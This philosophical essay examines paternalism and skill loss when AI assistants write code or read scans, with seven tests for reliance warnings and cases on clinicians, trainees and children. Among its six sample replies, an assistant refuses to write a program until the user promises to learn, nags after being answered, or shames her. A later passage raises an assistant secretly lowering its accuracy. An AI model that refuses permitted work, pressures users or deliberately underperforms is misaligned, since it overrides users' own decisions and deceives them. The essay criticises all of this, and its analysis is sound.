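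Galley also draws on Seana Shiffrin, who thinks the insult in paternalism is substituting your own judgement for another person's in a matter that is theirs to decide. In Shiffrin's example, someone refuses to help a friend with a carpentry project because the friend depends on others too often and would benefit from learning to work alone. He is being paternalistic if he simply refuses for that reason, but not if he explains it and persuades the friend. Hardly anyone has a right to a friend's help with carpentry, so if Shiffrin is correct, an AI company can't escape the charge of paternalism by pointing out that it owes nobody its help.

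People can resent such treatment even when they know the other person is better informed. In an example from *Identity Threat*, Ursula may admit that Tina would make a wiser choice about where to study and still resent it when Tina steers her, because knowing more doesn't entitle Tina to guide Ursula's life. Likewise, the analyst can accept that her assistant has access to more of the research on skills than she does without accepting that it should decide how she spends her evenings.

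Galley replies that each of Tsai's three conditions is a matter of degree. Every attempt at persuasion involves a little distrust, because there would be no point in telling someone what you were sure she already knew. Peter's faults were the amount of evidence, the timing, his certainty and his unwillingness to listen. Galley would object much less if Peter had sent Claire one article that she might have missed, acknowledged that the decision was hers and asked what she thought.

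*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees with Tsai that giving someone reasons can be wrong, but holds that it is wrong because it goes against the hearer's will. On that view, even one gentle sentence can wrong a user who has told the assistant to leave the subject alone, but the assistant can give six paragraphs to a user who asked for everything it could find without wronging them.

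Begon's *Recent Work on Paternalism* reviews another reply, which is that distrust need not be insulting because we all reason badly sometimes. If so, the fault may lie in acting on the distrust. A person's autonomy would then be a reason for others to set aside their doubts about her judgement, even when those doubts are justified. This seems the most useful version for a designer. Anyone who writes a warning must suspect that some users haven't thought about their skills, and will often be right. The designer goes wrong if the assistant still acts on that suspicion after the user has answered.

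How personal the message is also matters. A health warning on a cigarette packet offends few smokers, partly because they all get the same one. A note about the analyst's own habits, like the feedback that seemed to help people in the fractions experiment, can seem more like a judgment of her. Such a note will probably offend less if it reports what happened, such as eleven programs this month, and lets her say whether that is a problem.

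### Seven tests for a reliance check

These objections suggest seven questions that a designer can ask about any reliance check:

1. Does the assistant return to the subject after she has answered? She already has the reasons, so unless something has changed, repetition can only wear her down.
2. Does she get her program later, or get a worse one? Either gives her a reason to say what the designer wants to hear.
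3. Are the facts one-sided? If they are, she makes her decision with a false picture of the risk.
4. Does the wording shame her? A person can change her behaviour to escape shame without learning anything about what she is choosing.
5. Does she have to justify her choice? It is hers to make, so "because I'd rather not program" should be enough.
6. Can she switch the check off? If she can't, even a polite message becomes something she has to put up with.
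7. Does "yes, I understand" end the matter? In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of soft paternalism, others may inform a person and point out defects in her reasoning, but must then respect her voluntary choice.

An assistant could accept her answer tonight and ask again tomorrow, which would pass the last test but fail the first. It could also argue with her for ten minutes tonight and never mention the subject again.

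One objection to the last test is that people often say "yes, I understand" when they don't, just to get rid of a message. But a careless answer about a skill she can relearn does the analyst little harm, and the assistant would have to question thousands of people who did understand to catch those who didn't. Someone who thinks the first year in a job is irreplaceable might want slightly more than a click from a trainee, which could justify a more clearly worded warning but would hardly justify quizzing the trainee.

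### Six replies to the analyst

It is nine in the evening and the report is due in the morning. The analyst asks for a program and adds that from now on she wants the assistant to write all her code. It might respond in any of these ways:

- *Silence.* It sends the program without comment.
- *One plain sentence.* It sends the program and adds, "You may learn less programming if I write all of it, so tell me if you'd like me to explain the code."
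- *A question.* Before starting, it asks, "Do you want to keep learning to program, or do you just need the reports done?"
- *Repeated reminders.* It puts the plain sentence under every program, even after she has replied that she knows and doesn't mind.
- *A shaming remark.* It sends the program with the words, "Most analysts would be embarrassed to need help with this."
- *Refusal.* It tells her that she may learn less by handing over her code, and that it will write the program once she agrees to learn how it works.

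Saying nothing passes all seven tests, because they test for pressure and it puts none on the user. Whether it is a good reply depends on whether she already knows about the risk. People who think her skills are none of the assistant's business will prefer it, but those who think nobody should give up a skill unknowingly will not. The only test they might disagree on is the one for one-sided facts, because a user who hears nothing about the risk sees only the benefit.

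The designer's reason for leaving out a warning matters too. Galley describes David, a professor on his way to give a lecture about vaccine misinformation, who meets a waitress planning to refuse all vaccines for her child. He says nothing because he has decided that she can't weigh evidence. Galley argues that this judgment makes his silence paternalistic, and that it would not be paternalistic if he had only wanted to drink his coffee in peace. Similarly, a company would insult its users if it left out a warning because it thought they were "too lazy to care", but not if it did so because they were busy.

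The plain sentence also passes every test if she can turn such messages off. She gets her program at once, the sentence is hedged, and she needn't answer it. By Tsai's argument, she has at most a small complaint, that the sentence implies she hadn't thought of this. She would have a bigger complaint if she had already asked the assistant not to raise the subject.

Reasonable people are most likely to disagree about the assistant's question. It delays the program, if only by the few seconds the user needs to answer, and it may feel like a request to justify herself. Begon quotes Feinberg's remark that "there is no such thing as a 'trivial interference'" with a person's sovereignty over her own life. But Feinberg allowed temporary interference to find out whether a choice is voluntary, and a person is more likely to think about a question than about a sentence she can skip. The assistant can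 avoid most of the dispute by sending the program first and asking the question underneath. The question then passes the test of delay, and it also passes the test of justification if the assistant accepts "just the reports" as a complete answer.

Repeated reminders fail the first and last tests, and the sixth if she can't stop them, even though every reminder may be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a programme of continual nagging among tactics that people could reasonably call manipulative. But it also describes a man who keeps offering rational arguments to someone who has made it clear that they are unwelcome, and treats this as excessive but not manipulative. Whether the reminders count as manipulation makes little difference to the analyst. She can get rid of them only by writing her own code, so they place a small burden on her decision. They may also fail the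 test of one-sidedness, since a fair sentence that she sees twenty times a day makes skill loss look more important than it is.

A weekly message to take one's tablets can be a kindness to people who forget, but the analyst hasn't forgotten the warning; she has already answered it. Sunstein, who favours nudges, writes that people who reject one may well have good reasons, because it is their life and they may know best how to live it. People can still disagree about when a reminder stops being a repetition. Another one is easy to defend if she moves to a job checking other people's code, but hard to defend if it comes the following Tuesday. After a year in the same job, there is a reasonable case for and against it.

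The shaming remark fails the fourth test, and also the third, because the assistant has no information about what most analysts would find embarrassing. In a case that Kiener takes from the philosopher Brookes Caloia, researchers in El Paso put mirrors inside the front of shopping carts to make shoppers more aware of themselves and their weight as they bought food. Caloia argues that this can make obese people feel ashamed, and that the distress may be severe enough to make the mirrors coercive. Coercion seems too strong a word for one rude line under a program, but the remark works in the same way, by making the analyst want to avoid shame, whatever she thinks about programming.

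Warnings can still appeal to emotion. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they give smokers no new information, because fear of lung cancer fits the facts. An equally frightening warning about losing the ability to write spreadsheet macros would exaggerate the harm. Milder wording is harder to judge. "You used to write these yourself" is true, but one analyst might find it encouraging while another hears a reproach. Cheerful wording such as "I'm sure you can do this one!" may embarrass a person who can't.

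The refusal fails at least four tests. The assistant doesn't give her the program, accepts none of her reasons for wanting it, doesn't let "yes, I understand" settle the matter, and repeats its condition every time she says no. She presumably couldn't switch the condition off either, since that would defeat its purpose. The case is the same as Shiffrin's carpenter, except that the assistant has explained itself. An explanation helps if it persuades her, but the assistant withholds the program even if it doesn't.

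Whether the refusal is also coercive depends on how we distinguish a threat from an offer. Kiener explains that a threat proposes to make someone worse off if she doesn't comply, while an offer proposes to make her better off, and that Robert Nozick asked what "worse off" should be measured against. If the baseline is what would normally happen, the refusal would be a threat, because assistants normally write code for people who ask. The baseline could also be what morally ought to happen. In that case, if nobody owes her a program, she loses nothing she was entitled to, and the assistant has only offered her one on certain terms. Nozick's answer is to use whichever course of events the person herself prefers. She prefers the normal one, so he would call the refusal a threat.

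How much pressure a warning creates may depend on the user's alternatives. Feinberg judged coercion by how harmful the person considers her alternatives and how much psychological pressure she is under. An analyst who can open a competitor's assistant in another window is in little difficulty, but one whose employer allows only this assistant, and whose report is due in twelve hours, may feel that she has no choice. *Escaping Paternalism Book Club* discusses a book in which the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman distinguish harmless interventions from troubling ones, partly by whether the person invited them and whether she has competitors to turn to.

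She will very likely agree to learn, wait for the program and then ignore the explanation. The designer learns nothing about what she wants, because at nine in the evening she would have agreed to almost anything. The check was meant to find out whether her choice was voluntary, but her answer to the check wasn't voluntary either. Some people would still defend the refusal in a school, where pupils are young and there to learn, or for an adult who had set the rule for herself, but it is much harder to defend for an adult who hasn't asked for it.

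### What is different about an AI

If a colleague told the analyst that she would forget how to program, that would be one opinion among many, and she could ask someone else. An assistant may give the same opinion to millions of people. If ten million users each spent five seconds a day reading a sentence about skill loss, they would together spend nearly 14,000 hours a day on it, which is a lot to ask when most of them already know what it says. And if a slightly alarming adjective changed the plans of one user in a hundred, one designer's choice of word would change 100,000 people's plans. The assistant's advice also leans the same way for all of them, whereas colleagues' advice partly cancels out because they disagree about which skills matter.

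The assistant also remembers what she has told it. This can improve a warning, for instance by letting it mention the promotion test she brought up. But in March she may also have confided that she feels like a fraud at work, and a warning that played on this would be very effective for the wrong reason. It would fit Susser and colleagues' description of online manipulation as targeting a person's vulnerabilities. A fair rule would be for the assistant to draw on the goals she has shared but not on her fears.

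Even sound arguments can mislead when a computer chooses which arguments each person sees. Thomas Mitchell, a philosopher at Oxford, makes this point about advertising and political campaigns that aim different messages at different audiences. A company could show anxious users the experiments that found harm and confident users the ones that found benefits. Each user would read only true statements, but nobody would get a fair picture. Begon warns that people who set the standard for a competent choice may also build in their existing mistrust of certain groups. If the assistant questioned users more closely because of their spelling or job title, some groups would have to prove their competence far more often than others.

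An assistant can argue well and never gets tired, so at midnight, when the analyst wants to go to bed, it could produce a tenth argument as easily as the first. Galley considers the worry that people who hear such arguments may simply defer to the speaker. Galley thinks this becomes a problem when the speaker gives reasons but leaves no room to argue back, which conveys an "authoritative air". If the analyst returned to programming because the assistant sounded so sure, she would have relied on an AI to decide how much to rely on AI. One argument, with an invitation to disagree, is less likely to have this effect than ten. The assistant should also be willing to concede, as Peter would never have done with Claire. If the analyst replies that she is leaving programming in the summer, the assistant should agree that the warning doesn't apply to her.

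The doctor in Faden, Beauchamp and King's example really was going to be upset. An assistant that told the analyst it would be sad to see her stop programming might not have that feeling, but it would still be relying on her reluctance to hurt anyone's feelings. That would be pressure, and very possibly deception as well.

Finally, the company that owns the assistant may have a financial interest in whether it warns users. The company may earn more when people depend on the assistant, which would give it a reason not to warn them. But a user who pays a fixed monthly price costs the company more in computing each time she asks for a program, so a warning that led her to write her own would save it money. OpenAI's rule against letting its assistant pursue an agenda or revenue would cover both cases. Some philosophers think influence can be manipulative even when only the motive is hidden, so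 a company that shows warnings should also say why it shows them, including anything it stands to gain.

### Silence steers people too

An assistant that writes code without comment still influences its users. Thaler and Sunstein argue that whoever arranges a choice will influence it, whether or not they mean to. A cafeteria manager, for example, has to put something at eye level. The maker of an assistant likewise has to decide whether a request for help with a program brings up a finished program or an explanation, and most people will take whatever comes first. If a finished program always arrives in ten seconds, some users will stop writing their own, even though nobody told them to.

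*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025) makes a related criticism of social media. It argues that personal autonomy requires people to act for reasons that fit their commitments and plans, and that social media algorithms encourage them to act for reasons unconnected to either. Effortless code could affect the analyst in the same way. Each night she might use it because it is quick, without considering her plan to become a better programmer. But the comparison is limited, because a social media algorithm chooses what its users see next, whereas she asked for a program and got it. Giving people what they ask for does influence them, but far less than choosing for them.

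The fact that every design steers people also doesn't entitle a designer to steer them wherever he likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation gives the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He is bound to bump into other passengers, and he uses this as cover to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. In the same way, the need for some default setting doesn't excuse one that a company chose to make people dependent, or one that a designer chose because he thinks everybody ought to program.

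The designer could let the analyst choose the default herself. The first time she asks for code, the assistant might offer two buttons of the same size, one for finished programs and one for programs with explanations, and remember her answer. This isn't perfectly neutral either, since one button has to come first and asking suggests the matter is important. But she can see both options and change her mind later. Asking her about every skill would waste her time, so the company will still have to pick a default for most of them.

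An assistant that steers its users can be more or less open about it. The encyclopedia distinguishes between seeing how the options are arranged, knowing that the arrangement is deliberate and what it is for, and knowing why it works. Students in the cafeteria see the fruit at eye level but may not realise that anyone put it there to improve their diet. An assistant could state all three, for example by telling the analyst that it explains code unless she turns this off, that the company wants beginners to learn, and that most people leave such settings alone. Telling users this may do little to weaken the default. In one study of end-of-life care, a default had just as much effect when people learned that someone had chosen it because defaults usually work.

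Designers can misjudge their own nudges. In experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum, left-wing respondents mostly supported nudges when the example had a liberal aim and opposed them when it had a conservative one, and right-wing respondents did the reverse. A designer who values programming will probably find his own reminders to practise harmless because he agrees with their aim. He can check by imagining the same technique with the opposite aim. Suppose the analyst enjoys writing her own code, and under every program she finishes, the assistant displays a message that it could have saved her twenty minutes. She replies that she knows and likes doing it herself, but the message appears again the next day. If the designer would call that pressure, his own reminders are pressure too.

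## Is individual consent enough when lost skills also harm others?

A junior analyst who forgets how to program mostly harms herself, but when a doctor can no longer recognise a growth in the bowel without AI, a patient who never agreed to her reliance on the software may die. An assistant could tell the doctor everything about skill loss and accept her decision without nagging, but that would not make the patient safer.

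### Harm to self and harm to others

Feinberg wrote separate volumes on the two subjects, *Harm to Others* (1984) and *Harm to Self*. In the sense that interested him, one person harms another by setting back her interests in a way that also wrongs her. Exposing someone to a risk usually doesn't wrong her if she has freely accepted it. The consent that matters is therefore that of the person who suffers, even when someone else made the choice.

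If a hospital makes its doctors practise regularly without AI to keep patients safe, it is not being paternalistic towards the doctors. It can require this even if it finds nothing wrong with their choice to rely on AI, such as poor information, fatigue or pressure. But it has to show that patients are at risk and that the practice would help them.

Feinberg, in a passage Arneson quotes, reserves to the individual only matters that don't directly involve other people's interests. "Directly" matters because almost anything a person does can affect somebody indirectly. In *On Liberty*, Mill considered the objection that someone who lets her mental faculties decline fails everyone who depends on her and can no longer do for society what she owes it. He admitted that this happens, but thought society could step in only where there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to an individual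 or to the public. He would punish nobody simply for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. If a person breaks no specific duty and hurts no identifiable person except herself, Mill called the injury to society "constructive" and thought society could bear it for the sake of freedom.

Like the policeman, a doctor treating a patient has a duty to others, but the analyst who lets her programming skills lapse usually doesn't. The analyst's country may be very slightly poorer for having one fewer programmer, but she never promised to provide one. If she signs off the calculations that set customers' premiums, however, she has a duty to check them, and her free choice to let her programming lapse doesn't excuse her if she can't.

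Mill also held that the wrong is the broken duty, whatever led to it. A man who fails to support his family is equally to blame whether he spent the money on luxuries or put it into the most prudent investment. By the same reasoning, a doctor who can't do her job when the software is down fails her patients equally whether she lost the skill through AI, a long sabbatical or idleness. This is a reason for hospitals to test what doctors can do unaided rather than ration their use of AI, since a doctor who relies on AI all week and passes the test has done nothing wrong.

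Gerald Dworkin classes professional licensing as "impure" paternalism, which restricts one group to protect another group who could have avoided the harm themselves. A patient could, in principle, look for a doctor who maintains their skills without AI. If he chose a clinic because it was cheaper, knowing that its doctors depended on AI, a rule against such clinics would be paternalistic towards him, though not towards the doctors. But few patients know how well their doctor performs without the software, and a sedated patient can't tell whether it is running. These patients haven't accepted the risk, so protecting them from it doesn't override a choice they made.

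### One hundred clinicians

Deciding what to do is harder when each person's reliance does very little damage but the damage adds up. In an invented example, a hospital has 100 clinicians, who can each rely fully on AI or not at all. A clinician who relies fully on it gains 5 units of benefit because her days are shorter and easier, but loses 2 because her own skill fades. Each of her 99 colleagues also loses 0.1, because they have one fewer person who can give a second opinion, teach a trainee or take over when the system fails.

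| What the clinicians do | Result for one clinician, Anna |
|---|---|
| Nobody relies on AI | 0 |
| Only Anna relies on it | 5 − 2 = +3 |
| All 100 rely on it | 5 − 2 − (99 × 0.1) = −6.9 |
| Everyone except Anna relies on it | −(99 × 0.1) = −9.9 |

Anna is 3 units better off if she relies on AI, whatever the other clinicians do. The same is true of every clinician, so they all rely on it and each ends up at −6.9.

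Warning the clinicians about their own skill loss doesn't change their decisions. If Anna hadn't known that her skill would fade, she would have valued full reliance at 5. Knowing this, she values it at 3, which is still a good reason to go ahead. An assistant could run a faultless reliance check on all 100 clinicians, and each would give informed consent and be right about her own interests.

A warning about the harm to her colleagues might have more effect, since Anna gains 3 by letting her skills lapse but causes them a total loss of 9.9. If she is generous, she may decide to keep her skills up. But if the other 99 still let theirs lapse, she ends up at −9.9 and each of them at −6.8, so she has given up a lot and barely helped anyone.

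A rule requiring practice could do much better. Suppose that regular practice without AI keeps a clinician's skill intact but uses up 3 of the 5 units she gains. Anna wouldn't choose to practise, because she would be left with 2 units instead of 3. If the rule makes everyone practise, each clinician ends up at +2. Each would still do better by skipping it, so somebody has to check, perhaps with a yearly test. Alternatively, the hospital could pay for enough of the practice time that practising uses up less than 2 of each clinician's units. Practising would then be in her own interest, so she would need no rule.

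Practising without the AI on patients would be a mistake if the AI finds growths that doctors miss, because those patients might have growths that go undetected. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recorded examinations with known answers.

Dworkin explains why such a rule need not be paternalistic even if its only purpose is to benefit the clinicians. He discusses a law against working more than forty hours a week. Every worker may want shorter hours, but each can do better by working longer when the others keep to the limit. The law then enforces the workers' own judgement. Anna and her colleagues might likewise vote for compulsory practice, each knowing that she would skip it if she could. A colleague who voted against it can't be said to want it, so the hospital has to justify the rule to her by the harm she would impose on the others.

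Feinberg called harm that builds up in this way *accumulative harm*. As Kernohan explains in *Rights against Polluters*, it comes from the actions of many people when no single person's action is enough to cause it. For example, the exhaust of many cars can make the air unhealthy even though one car's exhaust does no harm. Skill loss may be more like this than like the invented example. If a hospital can get through an AI breakdown as long as 20 of its 100 clinicians can work unaided, the first 80 to lose their skills put nobody in danger, but the 81st does. It would be unfair to blame the 81st more than the others. Kernohan concludes that pollution regulation should focus on preventing harm to people's interests, because rights can't justify protection against harms of this kind. Similarly, the hospital could pay 25 clinicians to keep up their skills instead of looking for someone to blame,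 which would also let the other 75 rely on AI as much as they like.

### When every assistant serves its user well

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a similar problem for a whole community. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease develops, and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor who works hard to diagnose a puzzling patient also adds a little to her profession's general knowledge. Other doctors benefit from that contribution, but she gets nothing for it. If an AI gives her the diagnosis, she has less reason to investigate the case herself and may never make that contribution.

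In the model, the AI helps each user make better decisions today, but general knowledge can still shrink until none is left. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. It can happen even though nobody has misled the users and none of them has misjudged her own interests.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, give a simplified version of the model:

*G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe*

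Here *G* is the current stock of general knowledge, *G′* is the stock in the next period, *δ* is the share that becomes outdated or is forgotten, *e* is people's average effort, and *λ* is how much each unit of effort adds. Suppose *δ* and *λ* are both 0.1. An effort of 0.8 then keeps the stock steady at 0.8. If AI halves the effort to 0.4, the stock falls to 0.76 in the next period, which few people would notice, but it keeps falling towards 0.4. It may fall further, because people with less general knowledge learn less from the same effort and so have less reason to make it.

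*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) applies a related argument to the training of professionals. Employers used to train beginners largely by accident, because beginners learned from doing the simple work that employers needed done. If AI does that work, each firm can save the beginners' salaries and plan to hire experienced people trained by other firms. This stops working once most firms do it, because too few are still training beginners. Lovett estimates that if firms stopped hiring beginners in 2023, they would not run short of experienced staff until between 2030 and 2045.

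Lovett sees a possible early sign in American payroll data that Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in relative terms between October 2022 and September 2025. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by over 8%. Young people who can't get a first job as a programmer haven't made any choice about relying on AI, so nobody could have asked for their informed consent.

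AI safety researchers have paid little attention to skill loss. Chalkidis and Søgaard (*Brainrot*, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of some 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to thinking and mental health, and none on deskilling. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, but the gap is large. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that skill loss is hard to detect in a single reply, unlike an insult or instructions for a weapon, and that companies have no apparent financial reason to reduce use of their products. They therefore want regulation as well as public information campaigns.

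### Employees and children

Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, argues against treating deskilling mainly as each person's own responsibility. People learn skills slowly, from others who have and value them, and in places that give them occasion to practise. We can't expect everybody to resist by willpower what their surroundings encourage them to do all day. If no senior colleague on the analyst's team debugs programs by hand any more, she may find it hard to follow advice to practise.

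Much of this is persuasive, though an analyst who has every Friday afternoon free to practise can't blame only her surroundings. Ferdman's concern is also narrower than the word "deskilling" suggests. Ferdman grants that losing the ability to code or weave baskets may be harmless, but holds that we should always worry about the decline of core capacities such as reasoning, caring for others, creativity and the will to persist. Ferdman thinks that exercising these capacities is part of what makes a human life go well. A legislature that restricted citizens for that reason would be open to the charge of hard paternalism, unlike a hospital that acts to protect patients.

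Some users don't meaningfully choose to rely on AI. Suppose the analyst's manager tells her to have AI write all her code. She may lose her job if she refuses, so she can do little to prevent the skill loss she is warned about. It would be better to warn the manager, but his firm has only a weak reason to care. Programming is useful to many employers, and Lovett draws on the economist Gary Becker's point that firms invest too little in such general skills because trained staff can take them to a competitor.

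Taking a job means accepting a good deal of direction about how to do it, and employers have long chosen the tools. The analyst has a stronger complaint if she accepted a low salary because the job was supposed to teach her to program. A fair employer would tell applicants that the job won't teach them this, and would give existing staff some paid time to maintain skills they will need elsewhere. A law requiring this would not be paternalistic if it protected employees from a decision their employer made for them.

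Trainees depend on their seniors in a similar way. Natali (2025) warns that if AI keeps solving the difficult cases, trainee clinicians may miss the chance to develop their own judgement, and a generation may be less prepared to work without it. The trainees did not decide how the hospital would use the software. The hospital may also miss the problem. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that deskilling can show up when someone does worse on a test she used to pass. A trainee who never acquired the skill has no earlier result, so the hospital has to compare her with previous years' trainees.

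Children are the clearest case of missing consent. A ten-year-old who has an assistant write all her stories can't foresee what it will be like to be an adult who writes badly. Mill disliked interference, but he pointed out that society has all of childhood to prepare people to run their own lives. Dworkin describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later see they were wise. She will probably be glad she was made to write a clear paragraph, but she probably won't feel that way about doing long division by hand every evening until she is sixteen. Because the parent is counting on her later agreement, he also has a reason to explain the rule and relax it as she grows up.

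Parents and schools can make this bet with some knowledge of the child, while an assistant may have no indication even that she is ten. Schools can also keep a child from being the only one who does her own homework. If the rest of the class hand in polished essays written by AI, hers may get the lowest mark, and her parents will have trouble persuading her that she is better off for having written it herself.

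### How likely is the harm?

No one has yet seen a profession lose its competence because of AI, and Lovett calls such a loss a prediction. Lovett does treat the weakening of individuals' unaided skill as established, partly because of the Polish colonoscopy study, but the later Norwegian trial found no such loss. The labour market evidence is also mixed. A Danish study Lovett cites found no effect on workers' earnings or recorded hours in the first two years of generative AI.

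The mathematical model is no more conclusive. In it, knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply when AI improves, and Kallel and El Louadi stress that nobody has measured how much they do. The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, the number of questions there fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. But programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats, and may be spending the time they save on harder problems. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, whereas real communities include older people who can pass on what they know. Robbins argues that adding them would change the model's main results.

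Kallel and El Louadi also question the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues consider the possibility that it can, and find that AI-generated knowledge would keep the stock of general knowledge from falling to zero, but that the same forces would still operate unless AI could fully replace what people contribute. If it did, the community would lose human skills but keep the knowledge.

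The uncertainty is a good reason to avoid drastic measures, but a weaker reason to avoid small, reversible ones. A hospital doesn't need proof that skills will collapse before it holds a yearly exercise with the software switched off. If its clinicians do well for several years, it can hold the exercise less often.

History is another reason for calm about skill loss. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* notes that gunpowder put archers out of work and the printing press did the same to copyists. Some people lost their livelihoods each time, but societies benefited overall. Ferdman mentions Socrates' worry that writing would weaken people's memories, though readers today are presumably glad to have writing.

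Still, people could tell whether a musket had worked without being good at archery. Lovett argues that AI differs from such tools because people need the old skill to notice when its output is plausible but wrong. How far this is true depends on how often AI is wrong and whether people can catch its errors. In an experiment that Lovett cites, about 81% of participants noticed errors in an AI's recommendations but kept following its bad advice. Lovett infers that they lacked the deeper knowledge needed to overrule it. They may also just have deferred to the AI, in which case more practice at the task might not have helped. Lovett accepts that if AI becomes reliable enough to work without human oversight, the problem will be lost jobs rather than lost expertise.

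### Can "harm to others" justify anything?

A government that wants to control people's private choices can usually point to some effect on others. Dworkin cites the Rhode Island Supreme Court, which upheld a motorcycle helmet law partly because injured riders might end up living at public expense. He thought this reasoning very dubious. It would also let the state forbid the analyst from handing her coding to an AI assistant, in case she lost her job and claimed benefits.

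Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, notes that enforcing morality would raise no special problem if all immoral conduct were socially harmful, because the law would then just be preventing harm. The English judge Patrick Devlin had argued that private immorality could damage society by weakening the morality its members share. The same argument, applied to competence, would allow a law against using an assistant for arithmetic. A writer in the magazine Reason complains that calling every widespread problem an "epidemic" hides the difference between risks that others impose on people and risks that people choose. The phrase "epidemic of deskilling" would likewise hide the difference between a surgeon whose lost skill could harm patients and a man who no longer writes his own birthday cards.

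Mill's demand for a definite risk is a good safeguard against unjustified restrictions. Anyone who proposes a compulsory limit on reliance on AI should be able to say whom it protects and what duty the restricted person owes them. A rule for surgeons or pilots can meet that standard, but a duty to do mental arithmetic for the sake of national competence can't.

The slow loss of shared knowledge that Acemoglu and colleagues describe is an awkward case because it could seriously hurt people, but nobody can say which people, and no user owes the public her effort. Mill would probably have called it constructive injury, but he was thinking of the occasional drunkard, not millions of people changing their habits within a few years because of the same few products. A government can respond without coercing anyone by paying for apprenticeships, teaching children to write and supporting places where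 professionals share what they learn. Taxpayers fund this, so it still needs a justification, but not the strict one that Mill required for punishing individuals.

### Who should act?

An assistant is poorly placed to prevent these harms by restricting its users. It sees Anna's requests but not whether 5 or 95 of her colleagues also rely on AI, and it can't make a rule that binds them all. If it refused to help her, she would either lose the 3 units while her colleagues kept using AI, or switch to a competitor's product. The company that makes the assistant would also be setting standards for a profession that never chose the company for that role.

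Acemoglu and colleagues consider the more radical remedy of making AI's recommendations deliberately less accurate so that people keep thinking. A summary from the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI (systems that give personalised advice or act on a user's behalf), followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. This might make sense in the model, but in a hospital it would mean giving doctors worse advice about today's patients to prevent an uncertain loss later. Kallel and El Louadi consider the remedy politically infeasible. An assistant that secretly made its advice less accurate would also be manipulating its users and endangering patients. Better sharing of human knowledge is a much more attractive option, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that it always helps in their model. A hospital could, for instance, publish its doctors' notes on difficult cases.

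Employers can act soonest, because they know which jobs become dangerous when the software fails and can schedule practice. Lovett suggests having beginners work unaided for a time before they get AI, and keeping some training free of it. But an employer that pays for practice may lose trained staff to one that doesn't. The design of the software also matters. Lovett cites a trial in which doctors who had to engage with an AI's reasoning, rather than just accept its answer, kept or improved their diagnostic accuracy.

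Professional bodies can remove that disadvantage by setting the same requirement for everyone. They could make doctors pass a periodic assessment without AI to stay registered, or offer a voluntary qualification to those who have kept the skill. The tests would have to be limited to skills that patients depend on, since a profession can also use exams to keep out competitors. Medicine, law and engineering have bodies that could do this, but programming and financial analysis mostly don't, and Lovett expects the problem to be worst in those two fields.

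Legislatures can address the remaining cases, including employees without bargaining power and schools without money. Lovett suggests they start with subsidies, tax credits and research, and treats even these as ideas to test.

This division of labour may seem to give AI companies too little responsibility. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They were rating 24 kinds of risk, most of them nothing like skill loss. But developers have information that nobody else has. A company could publish anonymised figures on how much of their work programmers or doctors now hand over entirely to AI, and how fast that share is growing. Professional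 bodies could then see a problem years before a shortage of experts revealed it.

An assistant can also help carry out a rule that a hospital or professional body has made. If Anna's hospital requires her to read twenty scans a month unaided, the assistant can withhold its opinion on those twenty even if she asks for it. It should tell her that the hospital made the rule and whom she can complain to. If she asks it to read every scan from now on, it can mention that her colleagues may need her to read scans when the system is down. She may care about that more than about her own skill, and perhaps nobody else has told her.
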